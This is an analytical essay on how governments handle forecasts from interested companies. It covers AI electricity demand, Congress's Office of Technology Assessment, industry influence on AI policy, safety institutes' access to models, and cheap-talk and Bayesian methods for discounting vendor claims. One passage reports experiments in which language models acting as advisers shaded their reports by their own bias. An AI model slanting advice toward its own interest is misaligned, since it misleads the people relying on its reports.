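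Bush's energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, told the US Chamber of Commerce in March 2001 that by some experts' calculations the internet used 8% to 13% of electricity. He then said that the country might need nearly 1,900 new power plants by 2020. The Berkeley laboratory had already prepared its rebuttal for Abraham's department. *U.S. Lab Study Says Computer Electricity Use Overestimated* (2001), from the government information service International Information Programs, had reported the laboratory's lower figure six weeks before the speech. According to Slate's *Whopper of the Week*, Abraham's spokesman said that the secretary had taken the 8% to 13% figure from a trade website, Networkmagazine.com.

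The administration's energy plan, published that May by the National Energy Policy Development Group (2001), called for 1,300 to 1,900 new plants. It credited the range to the EIA, whose forecasts of electricity use would have been available without Huber and Mills's work. Their influence on the plan was therefore probably small, though the EIA had raised its growth forecast to 1.8% a year in November 2000, partly after reconsidering computers and other appliances. According to the plan, if demand grew by 1.5% a year instead of 1.8%, the country would need at least 60,000 fewer megawatts of new plant, about 15% of the total.

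Even the lower rate proved much too high. American electricity sales grew by only about half a per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, as factories closed and lights and appliances became more efficient. Companies built more than 200,000 megawatts of gas-fired plant in the early 2000s, and several of the owners, including Mirant and Calpine, went bankrupt. Deregulation and cheap gas are better explanations for that building boom than the magazine article.

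Data centres used about 2% of American electricity in 2010. NASEO, the association of state energy officials, compared that figure with Huber and Mills's Forbes forecast in a 2026 presentation on how inaccurate past forecasts had been. The comparison is a little unfair because Huber and Mills also counted desktop computers, but including those would not have closed the gap.

The National Mining Association and a coal power coalition sponsored Mills's sequel, *The Cloud Begins With Coal* (Mills, 2013). In April 2025 he testified to Congress again, alongside the president of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, at a hearing called "America's AI Moonshot" (House Subcommittee on Economic Growth, Energy Policy, and Regulatory Affairs, 2025).

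### Fifty gigawatts

By 2025 the largest forecasts came from companies that wanted to buy the power. In March of that year Anthropic asked the White House to set a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by 2027. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and 50 gigawatts used continuously would be about a tenth of the country's electricity. In July the company said that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, a year later than its first request, and that training a single leading model would take 5 gigawatts by then. In October OpenAI urged the government to help build 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity every year for the whole economy. It calculated that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51.

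A company that buys electricity gains if a country builds too much capacity and somebody else pays for the surplus, because power becomes cheaper and easier to get. State regulators usually let utilities earn a return on what they invest, so a forecast that justifies new lines and plants also raises utilities' profits.

The government acted on several fronts:

- In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and for the power lines and plants that serve them.
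- The Energy Department used emergency powers to keep old plants running, starting in May with a Michigan coal plant that was due to close within days.
- In October Chris Wright, the energy secretary, told federal regulators to consider national rules for connecting any customer larger than 20 megawatts to the transmission grid.

To justify keeping plants open, the US Department of Energy warned in a July 2025 study that the risk of outages could rise a hundredfold by 2030. It assumed that data centres would add 50 gigawatts by then, a midpoint between several outside projections, and that only new plants in the most advanced stages of planning would be built. The warning depends on both assumptions, and the second is weaker because developers usually build more plants when prices rise.

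### One data centre, six applications

Utilities base much of their forecasts on requests from customers who want to connect to the grid. A request can be cheap to file, and a developer who needs power quickly has good reason to file several.

Suppose an AI company needs one data centre and asks two developers to compete for the job. Neither knows where it can get power soonest, so each applies to three utilities for 300 megawatts. The six applications total 1,800 megawatts, but the company will build only one data centre. If the 300 megawatts included a margin and the building draws only 200 at its peak, the utilities' queues have overstated demand by a factor of nine. The utilities haven't made a mistake, but each sees only its own applications, often filed under the name of a shell company, so anyone adding up their lists can't tell which applications are duplicates.

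Two cases suggest how large the effect can be. By late 2025, customers in Texas had asked the grid operator for more than 200 gigawatts, mostly for data centres, although the state's record peak demand was 85.5 gigawatts. The operator had found that connected data centres drew only about half the power they had requested. In Ohio, regulators ruled in July 2025 that new data centres must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests at the utility AEP Ohio then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the withdrawn requests may have been for real projects that the charge made unprofitable, rather than duplicates.

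Utilities discount their queues, but perhaps not by enough. The consultancy Grid Strategies added up their forecasts in November 2025 and got about 90 gigawatts of additional data centre demand by 2030. Market analysts, who work from sales of chips and equipment, expected about 65 gigawatts.

### Independent projections

In December 2024 the Berkeley laboratory published a new report on data centres, which Congress had requested and Koomey had co-written. The laboratory again multiplied the number of machines by their power use and running hours, this time starting from shipments of AI chips. It estimated that American data centres had used 58 TWh in 2014 and 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and that they would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. If data centres run at half their capacity on average, as the report assumed, the projected increase from 2023 to 2028 would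 require 34 to 92 gigawatts of additional capacity.

Anthropic's 50 gigawatts falls inside that range. In 1999 the estimate from an interested party was eight times the independent one, but the companies' figures are now close to what independent analysts expect. National statistics did not show the growth Mills expected, but they now support the forecasters, with American electricity use setting records in 2024 and 2025 after more than a decade of little growth.

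Mills had estimated that internet companies' large computers and web servers used 124 TWh in 1998. According to the new figures, American data centres did not use that much until after 2018.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mostly rich countries and sells neither chips nor power, made a later projection in November 2026. Data centres worldwide used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The agency expects them to use 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities causing about three-quarters of the increase. Their use would grow by nearly 16% a year, close to the 17% the agency recorded in 2025.

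Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reports that the IEA does not expect companies to build every planned site. Projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and grid connections, memory chips and power equipment are all in short supply. Under 120 gigawatts of data centres running at half capacity would use the extra 515 TWh that the IEA expects worldwide, and developers had requested more than that in Texas alone.

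Slow grid connections can make a forecast look too high by keeping customers from using power they would have bought, so actual use in 2030 will not show how much companies wanted. National totals also hide local strain. In 2000, Seattle's utility expected a handful of data centres to raise its average load by nearly 25%, when Berkeley's national figure for all office equipment was around 3%. In 2023, data centres used about a quarter of Virginia's electricity.

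### Who pays for a wrong forecast

Suppose a utility builds lines and substations that cost $100 million a year for data centres that promised to use 1,000 megawatts, but they use only 400. If the owners pay only for what they use, they contribute $40 million, and the utility's other customers pay the remaining $60 million, or $60 a year each for a million households. Under a rule like Ohio's, the owners would pay at least $85 million and the households at most $15 each. That protection ends when the contract expires or if the owner goes bankrupt, but a power line lasts 40 years or more. When private investors build a power plant without a guaranteed return, as many did in the early 2000s, they bear the loss.

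A forecast that is too low leads to shortages, higher prices and, in bad weather, blackouts, so households pay for that error too. The best argument for building early on an uncertain forecast is that an electricity shortage does more harm than a surplus of the same size.

In some markets, a high demand forecast raises what customers pay before anyone knows whether it is right. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions in which power plant owners promise to have their plants available in a future year. PJM uses its own demand forecast to decide how much capacity to buy. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 the next year and $329 the year after. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $23 billion, roughly half the cost of three auctions, to existing and expected data centres. If some of the expected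 data centres are never built, customers will already have paid for the capacity to supply them.

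## Did the forecasts displace independent assessment of risk?

Koomey's group at the Berkeley laboratory had corrected Mills's electricity figures by the end of 1999, but the energy secretary repeated the old ones in 2001. Officials can quote a forecast from an interested party even when an independent assessment is available, so the repetition alone does not show that the forecast displaced the assessment. That would require evidence that the assessment was missing, late or ignored because of the forecast.

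Suppose Calder Meters, an invented maker of leak-detecting water meters, adds a valve that shuts off a household's water when the alarm sounds, and nobody at the water ministry studies what happens when a valve fails. If officials cancelled the study because Calder had persuaded them that every home would soon have a meter, the forecast displaced it. If the ministry had dismissed its engineers a year earlier to save money, the study would not have happened whatever Calder predicted. In both cases, an outsider reading the ministry's papers would find a large adoption forecast and no study.

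### What officials had, and when

Fourteen cases, from machine translation in 1954 to the electricity forecasts of 2025, have left enough of a record to compare.

| Forecast or promise | Independent assessment | When it appeared | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1954 | ALPAC's comparison with human translators | 12 years after the first demonstration | Stopped most of the funding |
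| Automation, 1955 | Studies for the 1966 national commission | 11 years after the first hearings | Did not adopt the proposed income guarantee |
| Cable television, 1972 | Posner's analysis and the empty UHF channels | About the time of the decision | Wrote the wired nation into the rules |
| Strategic Computing, 1983 | Computer scientists' warnings about AI in battle | A year after the plan | Carried on |
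| Internet traffic, 1998 | Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates, though they worked for AT&T | The same year as the official report | Had already published the claim |
| Health records savings, 2005 | The Congressional Budget Office's review | Nine months before the law | Congress had the lower estimates; the president quoted the higher one |
| Health records safety, 2005 | The Institute of Medicine's report | After the first bonus payments | Congress adopted part of it five years later |
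| Connected devices, 2010 | British and American officials' own security findings | Almost two years before Mirai | Advised against a specific law |
| Industrie 4.0, 2011 | A jobs estimate from the Federal Employment Agency's institute | Three years after the funding decision | Debated training and working conditions |
| AI and growth, 2017 | Acemoglu's and the OECD's estimates | Seven to eight years later | Britain adopted the OECD's range |
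| British public sector savings, 2025 | The National Audit Office's caveats about automating a third of tasks | Ten months before the announcement | Ministers quoted £45 billion; the Treasury left it out of budgets |
| Human-level AI, 2025 | METR's data and a survey of researchers | Two months and 16 months before the speech | The Commission named three company heads and one academic |
| Electricity for computing, 1999 | Berkeley's recalculation and the EIA's forecast | Before the 2001 energy plan | The secretary quoted the larger share; the plan used the EIA's range |
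| Electricity for AI, 2025 | Berkeley's projection for Congress | Three months before Anthropic's request | Used a midpoint of outside projections |

Seven of the fourteen assessments arrived before officials acted or spoke, or at about the same time, which suggests that forecasts did not simply crowd out analysis. How officials used an assessment depended a good deal on their task. Officials writing a budget or a national plan mostly used the cautious figures, or at least left out the large ones, while those giving speeches used the large ones.

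Only three of the assessments dealt mainly with a danger to people's safety or security, and these fared worse. The warnings about battlefield AI and records software both came after the government had committed itself. Officials knew about default passwords on connected devices before the Mirai attacks but chose to wait.

The decision by the Federal Trade Commission's staff to wait comes closest to documented displacement among the cases in the table, because the staff gave the technology's great potential for innovation as a reason. But the staff had assessed the risk correctly, so the technology's promise delayed a rule rather than an assessment. For records software, the recession probably explains the order of events better than RAND's forecast does, since Congress wanted to distribute the money quickly and a safety study would have delayed it.

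Historians, auditors and journalists wrote about most of the fourteen cases because a forecast had become famous or gone wrong, so the cases are not a random sample. If a forecast ever kept people from proposing a study, it would have left very little to write about.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Something like the second version of Calder's story did happen in the United States, when Congress closed its own technology assessment office during a round of budget cuts.

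Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972 because its members had few technical experts of their own. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett had complained that committees took advice from "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Bartlett was describing self-interested forecasts, although they came from scientists rather than companies. Some opponents feared the OTA would become an anti-industry "Office of Technology Harassment". The management writer Peter Drucker predicted a fiasco, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*.

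Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office. Committee chairmen requested most of the studies. A staff of fewer than 200 consulted perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year. At its height, the office published 20 to 30 reports annually, each costing around half a million dollars. The reports gave Congress options, with the case for and against each, but did not recommend one.

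Some of the work of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment changed decisions about technology that somebody wanted to sell or buy. In 1983 the office reviewed the research on polygraphs and found no scientific basis for using them to screen employees. Five years later Congress strictly limited employers' use of them. In 1994 the Social Security Administration wanted more than $1 billion of new computers. The office judged the purchase sound but found that the agency had not thought enough about what the computers were for, and Congress used options from the office's report to save several hundred million dollars.

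The Office of Technology Assessment made its most determined enemies through its work on missile defence. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against Soviet missiles. The next year a physicist under contract to the office concluded that the chance of its working as advertised was "so remote" that it should not guide national policy. The Pentagon objected. In a 1988 study, the office projected that the system would destroy at best "a modest fraction" of incoming missiles, and Democrats used the study to argue for a smaller programme. Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's independence but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the programme.

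A few conservative Republicans tried and failed to end funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1993. In November 1994 their party won both houses of Congress after promising to cut spending. *On the Edge* (1995), a report by the American Institute of Physics' news service, said that the new leaders wanted to cut $200 million from Congress's own $2.4 billion budget. OTA cost $22 million, which was 11% of the intended cut and less than 1% of the budget. Congressional Quarterly called it "an easy kill" because it had no large group of supporters to protect it. On 27 July 1995, House and Senate negotiators agreed to close the office, according to Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*, and it shut on 29 September.

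Blair (2013), in *Closing OTA*, argues that the office was "conveniently symbolic" because congressional leaders could claim to have abolished a whole agency while giving up very little. Blair had been one of its assistant directors, so he had reason to think well of it, but his argument is supported by Congress's decision to turn down a proposal that would have kept the office's function and saved about a third of the money. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican on the office's board, had proposed moving it into the Congressional Research Service with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million.

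The Office of Technology Assessment also had weaknesses. A report could take 18 months or more, and several members of Congress said that studies arrived after they had voted. Critics said that the office duplicated other agencies' work, a complaint that the Democratic senator Jim Sasser passed on from colleagues as early as 1979. The office's *The OTA Legacy* answers that the General Accounting Office mainly evaluated existing programmes and the Congressional Research Service gave quick information, while its own staff did longer technical studies.

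None of these accounts blames technology companies or their forecasts. A president's vision did hurt the office, but it seems to have mattered less than the budget. The "easy kill" remark suggests that too few people defended the office. Companies could have done so, since many of their experts had advised it, but failing to defend the office would be a much less serious fault than displacing it.

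### What Congress lost

The Office of Technology Assessment published *Bringing Health Care Online*, a study of computers in medicine, in the month it closed in 1995. The office warned that the systems were expensive to install and that their benefits might be hard to measure directly, even when everyone was happy with them. It described "islands of automation", departments whose computers did not connect to anybody else's. These might stay unconnected, it said, because some organisations regarded patient records as company property and their computer systems as a competitive advantage. RAND's researchers identified much the same problem in 2013, after the government had spent billions.

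The office had also paid for a review of the savings. *Potential savings from using information technology applications* (1996) cites national estimates of $5 billion to $8 billion a year from fully automating administration. RAND's $77 billion also covered shorter hospital stays and nurses' time, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the lower estimate rested on a narrower claim that was easier to check. Hillestad (2005) conceded in RAND's own briefing, ten years after the office closed, that there was still "very limited published evidence" of benefits.

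Congress had a sceptical review of RAND's forecast from the Congressional Budget Office and passed the law anyway, so keeping the Office of Technology Assessment might not have changed the outcome. The office would also have been too slow in some cases. An eighteen-month assessment begun when the Commerce Department made its claim about internet traffic in April 1998 would have finished in October 1999, only months before telecommunications shares began to collapse. The stronger argument for the office is that its staff routinely looked for harm. The 1972 law required them to give early warning of a technology's adverse effects as well as its benefits, whereas the Congressional Budget Office mainly estimates what laws will cost.

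Congress later rebuilt part of this capacity in the General Accounting Office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The work began with a $500,000 pilot, which produced a report on biometric border controls in 2002. GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than the Office of Technology Assessment had produced in a typical year. In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team of 49 analysts and planned to increase it to 140. Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for the office in 2019, but the final budget included no money for it.

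### Evidence about AI companies

Researchers have tried to observe companies' influence on AI policy directly, by asking people who work on it, reading hearing transcripts and counting what companies cite.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) draws on 17 interviews conducted in January and February of that year with congressional staff, academics and think tank experts. In 15 of them, interviewees named agenda-setting as a way companies influenced American AI policy. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13, and the use of money and computing power to shape academic research came up in 10. Interviewees described executives who told officials that regulation would make the United States lose the race with China, and company workshops on which harms officials should worry about. One former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue in the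 "technical weeds", where they have the figures and officials do not.

Nine interviews also covered information management, meaning withholding facts or choosing which ones to release. One expert cited OpenAI's disclosing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Withholding information hinders independent assessment more directly than a forecast does, because nobody outside a company can assess a system's risks without knowing what is in it.

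Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. Their main worry was that rules would be too weak or would never come, and only three discussed the possibility of large companies using rules to keep out competitors.

These are opinions about influence, not measurements of it. Wei and colleagues invited nobody who worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI, and they found some of the experts through people they knew. The interviewer also showed each expert a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered. The experts could add others, but agenda-setting was already in the table, so we can't tell how many would have thought of it unprompted.

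Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for industry influence in six public hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were defending American values. Some senators also left out the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, included curing cancer in a list of AI's "enormously productive uses".

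It is harder to show that the senators got these ideas from the companies. William Dally of Nvidia said at the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Leach quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same image at the first. The largest promise in the study came from an academic, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach did all the coding alone and set out to find ideas that favoured industry, so the study is better evidence that such ideas were present than of how common they were. It also gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one passage and 16 in another.

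One exchange comes closer to showing that officials ignored a warning because of a forecast. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who testified at the second hearing, had signed a 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months. Blumenthal said at that hearing that he did not think a pause would happen, because the industry was in a gold rush. He had heard the independent experts and set their proposal aside because he considered the technology's advance unstoppable. But he may simply have been right about what companies would do, since none of them paused.

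Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited fewer sources than universities and civil society groups did in public comments of the same length. This gives little support to the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. The interviews are consistent with this, since only one expert mentioned information overload.

The study may miss some industry influence for two reasons. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms send informal letters and leave the legal case to their associations. The study also compares comments at equal length, which removes any advantage from writing more. If a company sends 40 pages and a university sends ten, the official still has four times as much company text to read. Businesses were the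 largest group of commenters, with 709 of the 2,664.

Tran and colleagues left out more than 10,000 comments under two pages long, mostly from individuals. They did not record what each citation was for, and they could not measure its effect because many of the dockets have not led to a rule. Most of the forecasts in the table reached government through white papers, commissioned studies, advisory boards and speeches, and few through public comments. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, examine more of these other channels, and the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* mentions lobbying, political donations, officials who own shares in the companies they regulate, and retaliation against whistleblowers and researchers. These examples show that the practices exist, but showing how much they matter requires a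 comparison with decisions that companies did not try to influence.

### Warnings that created assessors

In 2023, forecasts from AI companies helped create new independent assessors of risk. On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Six days later all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June Sunak announced a summit on AI safety, which was held at Bletchley Park in November. Around the time of the summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test powerful models, and the governments present backed an international scientific report on the risks, led by Bengio. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January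 2025.

The companies' warnings can't be the only cause. In April 2023, a month before the Downing Street meeting, Britain had announced £100 million for an AI taskforce, which later became the institute. Academics were also raising the alarm, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that May to speak freely. But a prime minister probably would not have organised a summit so fast if the people building the technology had called the danger imaginary. The companies had a stake in their forecasts of harm, but those forecasts helped persuade the government to hire people to check them, which governments had not done when they quoted the consultancies' growth forecasts in 2017.

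Some critics say that these warnings displaced attention to harm that AI was already doing, such as biased decisions and surveillance. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared manifestos by a group that expects AI to cause catastrophe, an investor who wants faster progress, and researchers concerned with present harms. They argue that deterministic visions of AI narrow the options that governments consider, and that warnings of catastrophe lead towards centralised control. They examined only these three texts, not government decisions, so their argument about policy is a hypothesis.

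Changes to the British and American AI safety institutes partly support the claim that forecasts displaced independent assessment of risk. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, told it to concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept its testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Both governments also dropped the word "safety", which people who feared catastrophe had promoted, so a preference for security and economic growth explains the changes better than the influence of any one forecast.

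Lutnick also asked the American centre to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments. In September 2025 the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were behind American ones in performance and security. Its tests may have been sound, but a body whose job includes defending an industry abroad has a reason to prefer some results over others, even though no company pays it.

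### Who lets the testers in

Neither institute began with a legal right to see a model. Leading companies had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test new models before release, but POLITICO reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had not given the British institute early access to their next models. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with the American institute, and the two governments' testers then examined new models from both companies before release. When access is voluntary, even testers who take no money from the companies can examine only the models the companies choose to share. The European Commission is in a stronger position, because the EU's AI Act lets it demand information about the most capable models and evaluate them itself.

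An outside tester also relies on company employees to explain what she is testing. OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said managers had objected to how he communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

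The public record does not show who is right. Any company with valuable secrets needs rules about sharing them, and employees can break those rules with good intentions. If Korbak's account is accurate, though, the company punished a researcher for exchanging the kind of information that makes outside testing possible. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees may now tell evaluators less because they can't be sure what they are allowed to share. The law that Amodei proposed in November would put evaluators inside the laboratories, where they could ask for documents by name, but they would still need employees to tell them which documents exist.

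## How policymakers can weigh an interested forecast

Companies will keep sending forecasts to governments, and often only the company knows how its product works. Officials therefore need a way to learn from a forecast without believing all of it. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s.

### What a biased adviser can credibly say

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models an adviser who knows a fact that a decision maker does not. The adviser can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it, a situation economists call cheap talk. The adviser wants the decision maker to choose a somewhat higher figure than the fact justifies, and both sides know by how much.

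Calder Meters, an invented maker of leak-detecting water meters, knows how much its meters would save. The water minister knows only that the saving is between nothing and $500 million, with every amount equally likely. She wants a budget equal to the saving. Calder wants a budget exactly $25 million higher, because conspicuous waste would lose it later orders. If the minister believed whatever figure Calder gave, Calder would add $25 million to the true one. She would learn to subtract $25 million, Calder would add more to compensate, and she would no longer learn anything from exact figures.

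A vaguer forecast can still be credible. Calder can say that the saving is small (under $67 million), medium ($67 million to $233 million) or large, and the minister can budget for the middle of the range, which is $33 million, $150 million or $367 million. If the true saving is $60 million, Calder would like a budget of $85 million. Saying "small" gets it $52 million less than that and saying "medium" gets it $65 million more, so Calder does better by telling the truth. Each range has to be $100 million wider than the one before, which is four times Calder's $25 million bias. Otherwise a firm whose true saving was just below a boundary would gain by claiming it was above.

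On a scale from 0 to 1, Calder's bias, b, is 0.05. The adviser can make N distinguishable statements only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. For b = 0.05, three statements give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the maximum is three. A bias of 0.01 allows seven. A bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the minister learns nothing. With three statements, her typical error falls from $144 million to $63 million, so an adviser with a known and modest bias is well worth hearing.

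A seller that earns money on every meter may want the largest possible budget whatever the saving, and then its claims about the size of the benefit aren't believable. *Cheap Talk*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Wolitzky, 2024), describes a question that such a seller can still answer believably. If a customer will buy at most one of two goods and the seller doesn't mind which, the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. In Wolitzky's example, its answer raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds. By the same reasoning, a minister may learn more by asking an AI company which of two departments should use its software first than by asking how much the software will save. The company must earn the same from either department, though, and Wolitzky doubts that it would stay honest if it had even a slight preference.

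*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) summarises laboratory experiments in which people acting as advisers revealed less as their interests diverged from those of the people they advised, but often still revealed more than the maximum predicted by Crawford and Sobel's theory. The researchers then gave eight language models the adviser's role. The models mostly reported the true value plus their bias, so anyone who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the true value.

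Officials seldom know how much to discount a vendor forecast. Cisco's forecast of connected devices in 2020 was 2.3 times too high, while Ericsson's forecast of devices on mobile networks was about 12 times too high, so no single discount would have corrected both.

Publishing an independent study can also change what a biased adviser can credibly say. In *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026), a company's headquarters commissions a public study of demand and then asks a regional manager whether her region is ready to expand. Good news about demand makes her keener to expand, so her account of local conditions becomes less believable just when headquarters most needs it. Jain and Roy apply this to treasuries and spending agencies, and suggest that a treasury could sometimes do better by keeping its detailed data private and publishing a coarser forecast.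 Their calculation leaves out what legislators and the press lose when a ministry publishes less. That loss looks larger than the gain, given that Parliament spent months extracting the method behind Britain's £45 billion figure.

### Claims that officials can check

If officials can verify a claim, a vendor can keep quiet but can't safely lie. Suppose a meter maker's products fail 1% of the time and it publishes the test results. A rival with a 2% failure rate now has to publish too, or the minister will assume its rate is worse. The firm with 3% then faces the same pressure, and so on, until only the worst maker gains nothing by publishing. This works only if the minister knows that failure tests exist and treats silence as bad news.

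In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985; final version 1986) conclude that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed about the subject and the parties' interests. Otherwise, competition is generally not enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe this condition as requiring that, whatever the truth is, somebody wants it known.

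In the 1990s, a dozen companies gave the same figure for internet traffic, but their agreement was no safeguard because none of them wanted the lower figure known. When the FCC set fees for small 5G antennas, by contrast, cities had every reason to challenge the industry's figures.

Consulting more interested parties can even make matters worse. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, studied parties that can hide evidence but can't falsify it. If disclosing evidence is expensive, each party discloses less when others also give evidence. A firm with fairly good results expects the others' evidence to partly correct the official's suspicions, so it has less reason to pay for disclosure itself. If hiding evidence is expensive, additional parties make everybody disclose more. As an example of a cost of concealment, they cite the $70 million that American regulators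 fined Honda in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of deaths and injuries over 11 years. A government therefore benefits more from consulting many companies if it also punishes them for withholding results.

### How far one claim should move an official

Most forecasts fall between pure cheap talk and checkable fact. Policymakers can weigh them using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

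Suppose that of 100 technologies like Calder's, 30 will bring large benefits and 70 will bring small ones. Without a vendor's forecast, the chance that any one of them will bring large benefits is 0.3. Suppose also that vendors predict large benefits for 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. They will then predict large benefits for about 27 of the 30 and 42 of the 70, or 69 technologies in all. Only 27 of those 69 will bring large benefits, so a vendor's forecast should raise a policymaker's estimate from 0.3 to about 0.39.

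A neutral assessor who says "large" in 80% of true cases and 20% of false ones would say it about 24 of the 30 good technologies and 14 of the 70 others. A technology she calls "large" therefore has a 24 in 38 chance, or 0.63, of being good. She recognises fewer good technologies than the vendor does, but her forecast is stronger evidence because she doesn't say "large" about most of the bad ones.

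If the vendor admits that the benefits are small, the chance falls to 0.10, the same as if the assessor had said so. Officials should therefore take a company seriously when it argues against its own interest, as SK Telecom did in 2023 when it conceded that the industry had expected too much of 5G.

Several matching forecasts are stronger evidence than one only if they are at least partly independent. If three vendors independently forecast "large", the chance rises to 0.59, nearly as high as one assessor would put it. If the second and third copied the first, it stays at 0.39. The four British estimates of about £40 billion in public sector savings shared a method and partly a source, so they are much closer to the second case.

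Suppose the meter programme costs $200 million and will save $500 million if the benefits are large and nothing if they are small. The minister should buy only if the chance of large benefits exceeds 40%. After Calder's claim it is 39%, so she should decline, but if she treated Calder as a neutral assessor she would put it at 63% and buy. She should hire the assessor before deciding. The assessor will say "large" about 43% of the time, which would raise the chance to 72% and make the expected gain from buying $160 million. Since she would decline if the assessor said "small", the assessment is worth about $70 million on average, less whatever the delay costs.

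All these results depend on the 0.9 and the 0.6, which are invented. An official can estimate the real values only by keeping a record of what vendors forecast and what happened.

### Checks before a forecast enters a budget

Policymakers can first check whether the author has published the method and named whoever paid for the work. RAND did both in 2005, so the Congressional Budget Office could critique its forecast in detail. The British government at first did neither for its £45 billion forecast. Policymakers can then check whether the forecast has a range and whether officials kept it. The press release on Mark Walport's review of connected devices dropped the range.

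An official should then check that the wording keeps the source's conditions. If the source estimates only a potential amount, a treasury can't treat it as money available to spend.

The Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed a way to check a forecast without knowing the technology. His method, reference class forecasting, is to find a group of similar finished projects, measure how far their results differed from their forecasts, and adjust the new forecast by the same amount. It works whether the earlier forecasters were overly hopeful or dishonest. In 2002 he and his colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 large transport projects and found that about nine in ten had cost more than forecast, with railways costing 45% more on average. They later found that rail lines carried, on average, about half the passengers that planners had forecast.

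The British Treasury has told departments since 2003 to adjust their estimates for optimism bias. The starting figures came from a review of large public projects by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. Officials add up to 24% to the estimated cost of standard buildings and up to 200% to that of equipment and software development, so they could first enter a £100 million computer system at £300 million. They then reduce the addition as the project team shows it has dealt with particular risks.

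The adjustment made the cost estimate for Edinburgh's trams much more accurate, but still far too low. The planners' basic estimate was £255 million. In 2004 consultants using Flyvbjerg's figures raised it to between £357 million and £400 million. The city finally paid £776 million, about twice the adjusted estimate, for a shorter line than planned.

The standard percentages cover costs and delays, but vendor forecasts mostly exaggerate benefits. Choosing a comparison group also takes judgement, which is difficult for AI. Anyone who judged AI research in 2025 by the promises made for machine translation in 1954 or the Fifth Generation in 1981 would have expected another disappointment, and would have been badly wrong about AI's results in mathematics in 2026. But the right comparison for estimating how much a ministry will save by installing AI is earlier government computer projects, whose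 record is poor. It's safer to forecast a technology's abilities separately from an organisation's savings, using the relevant history for each.

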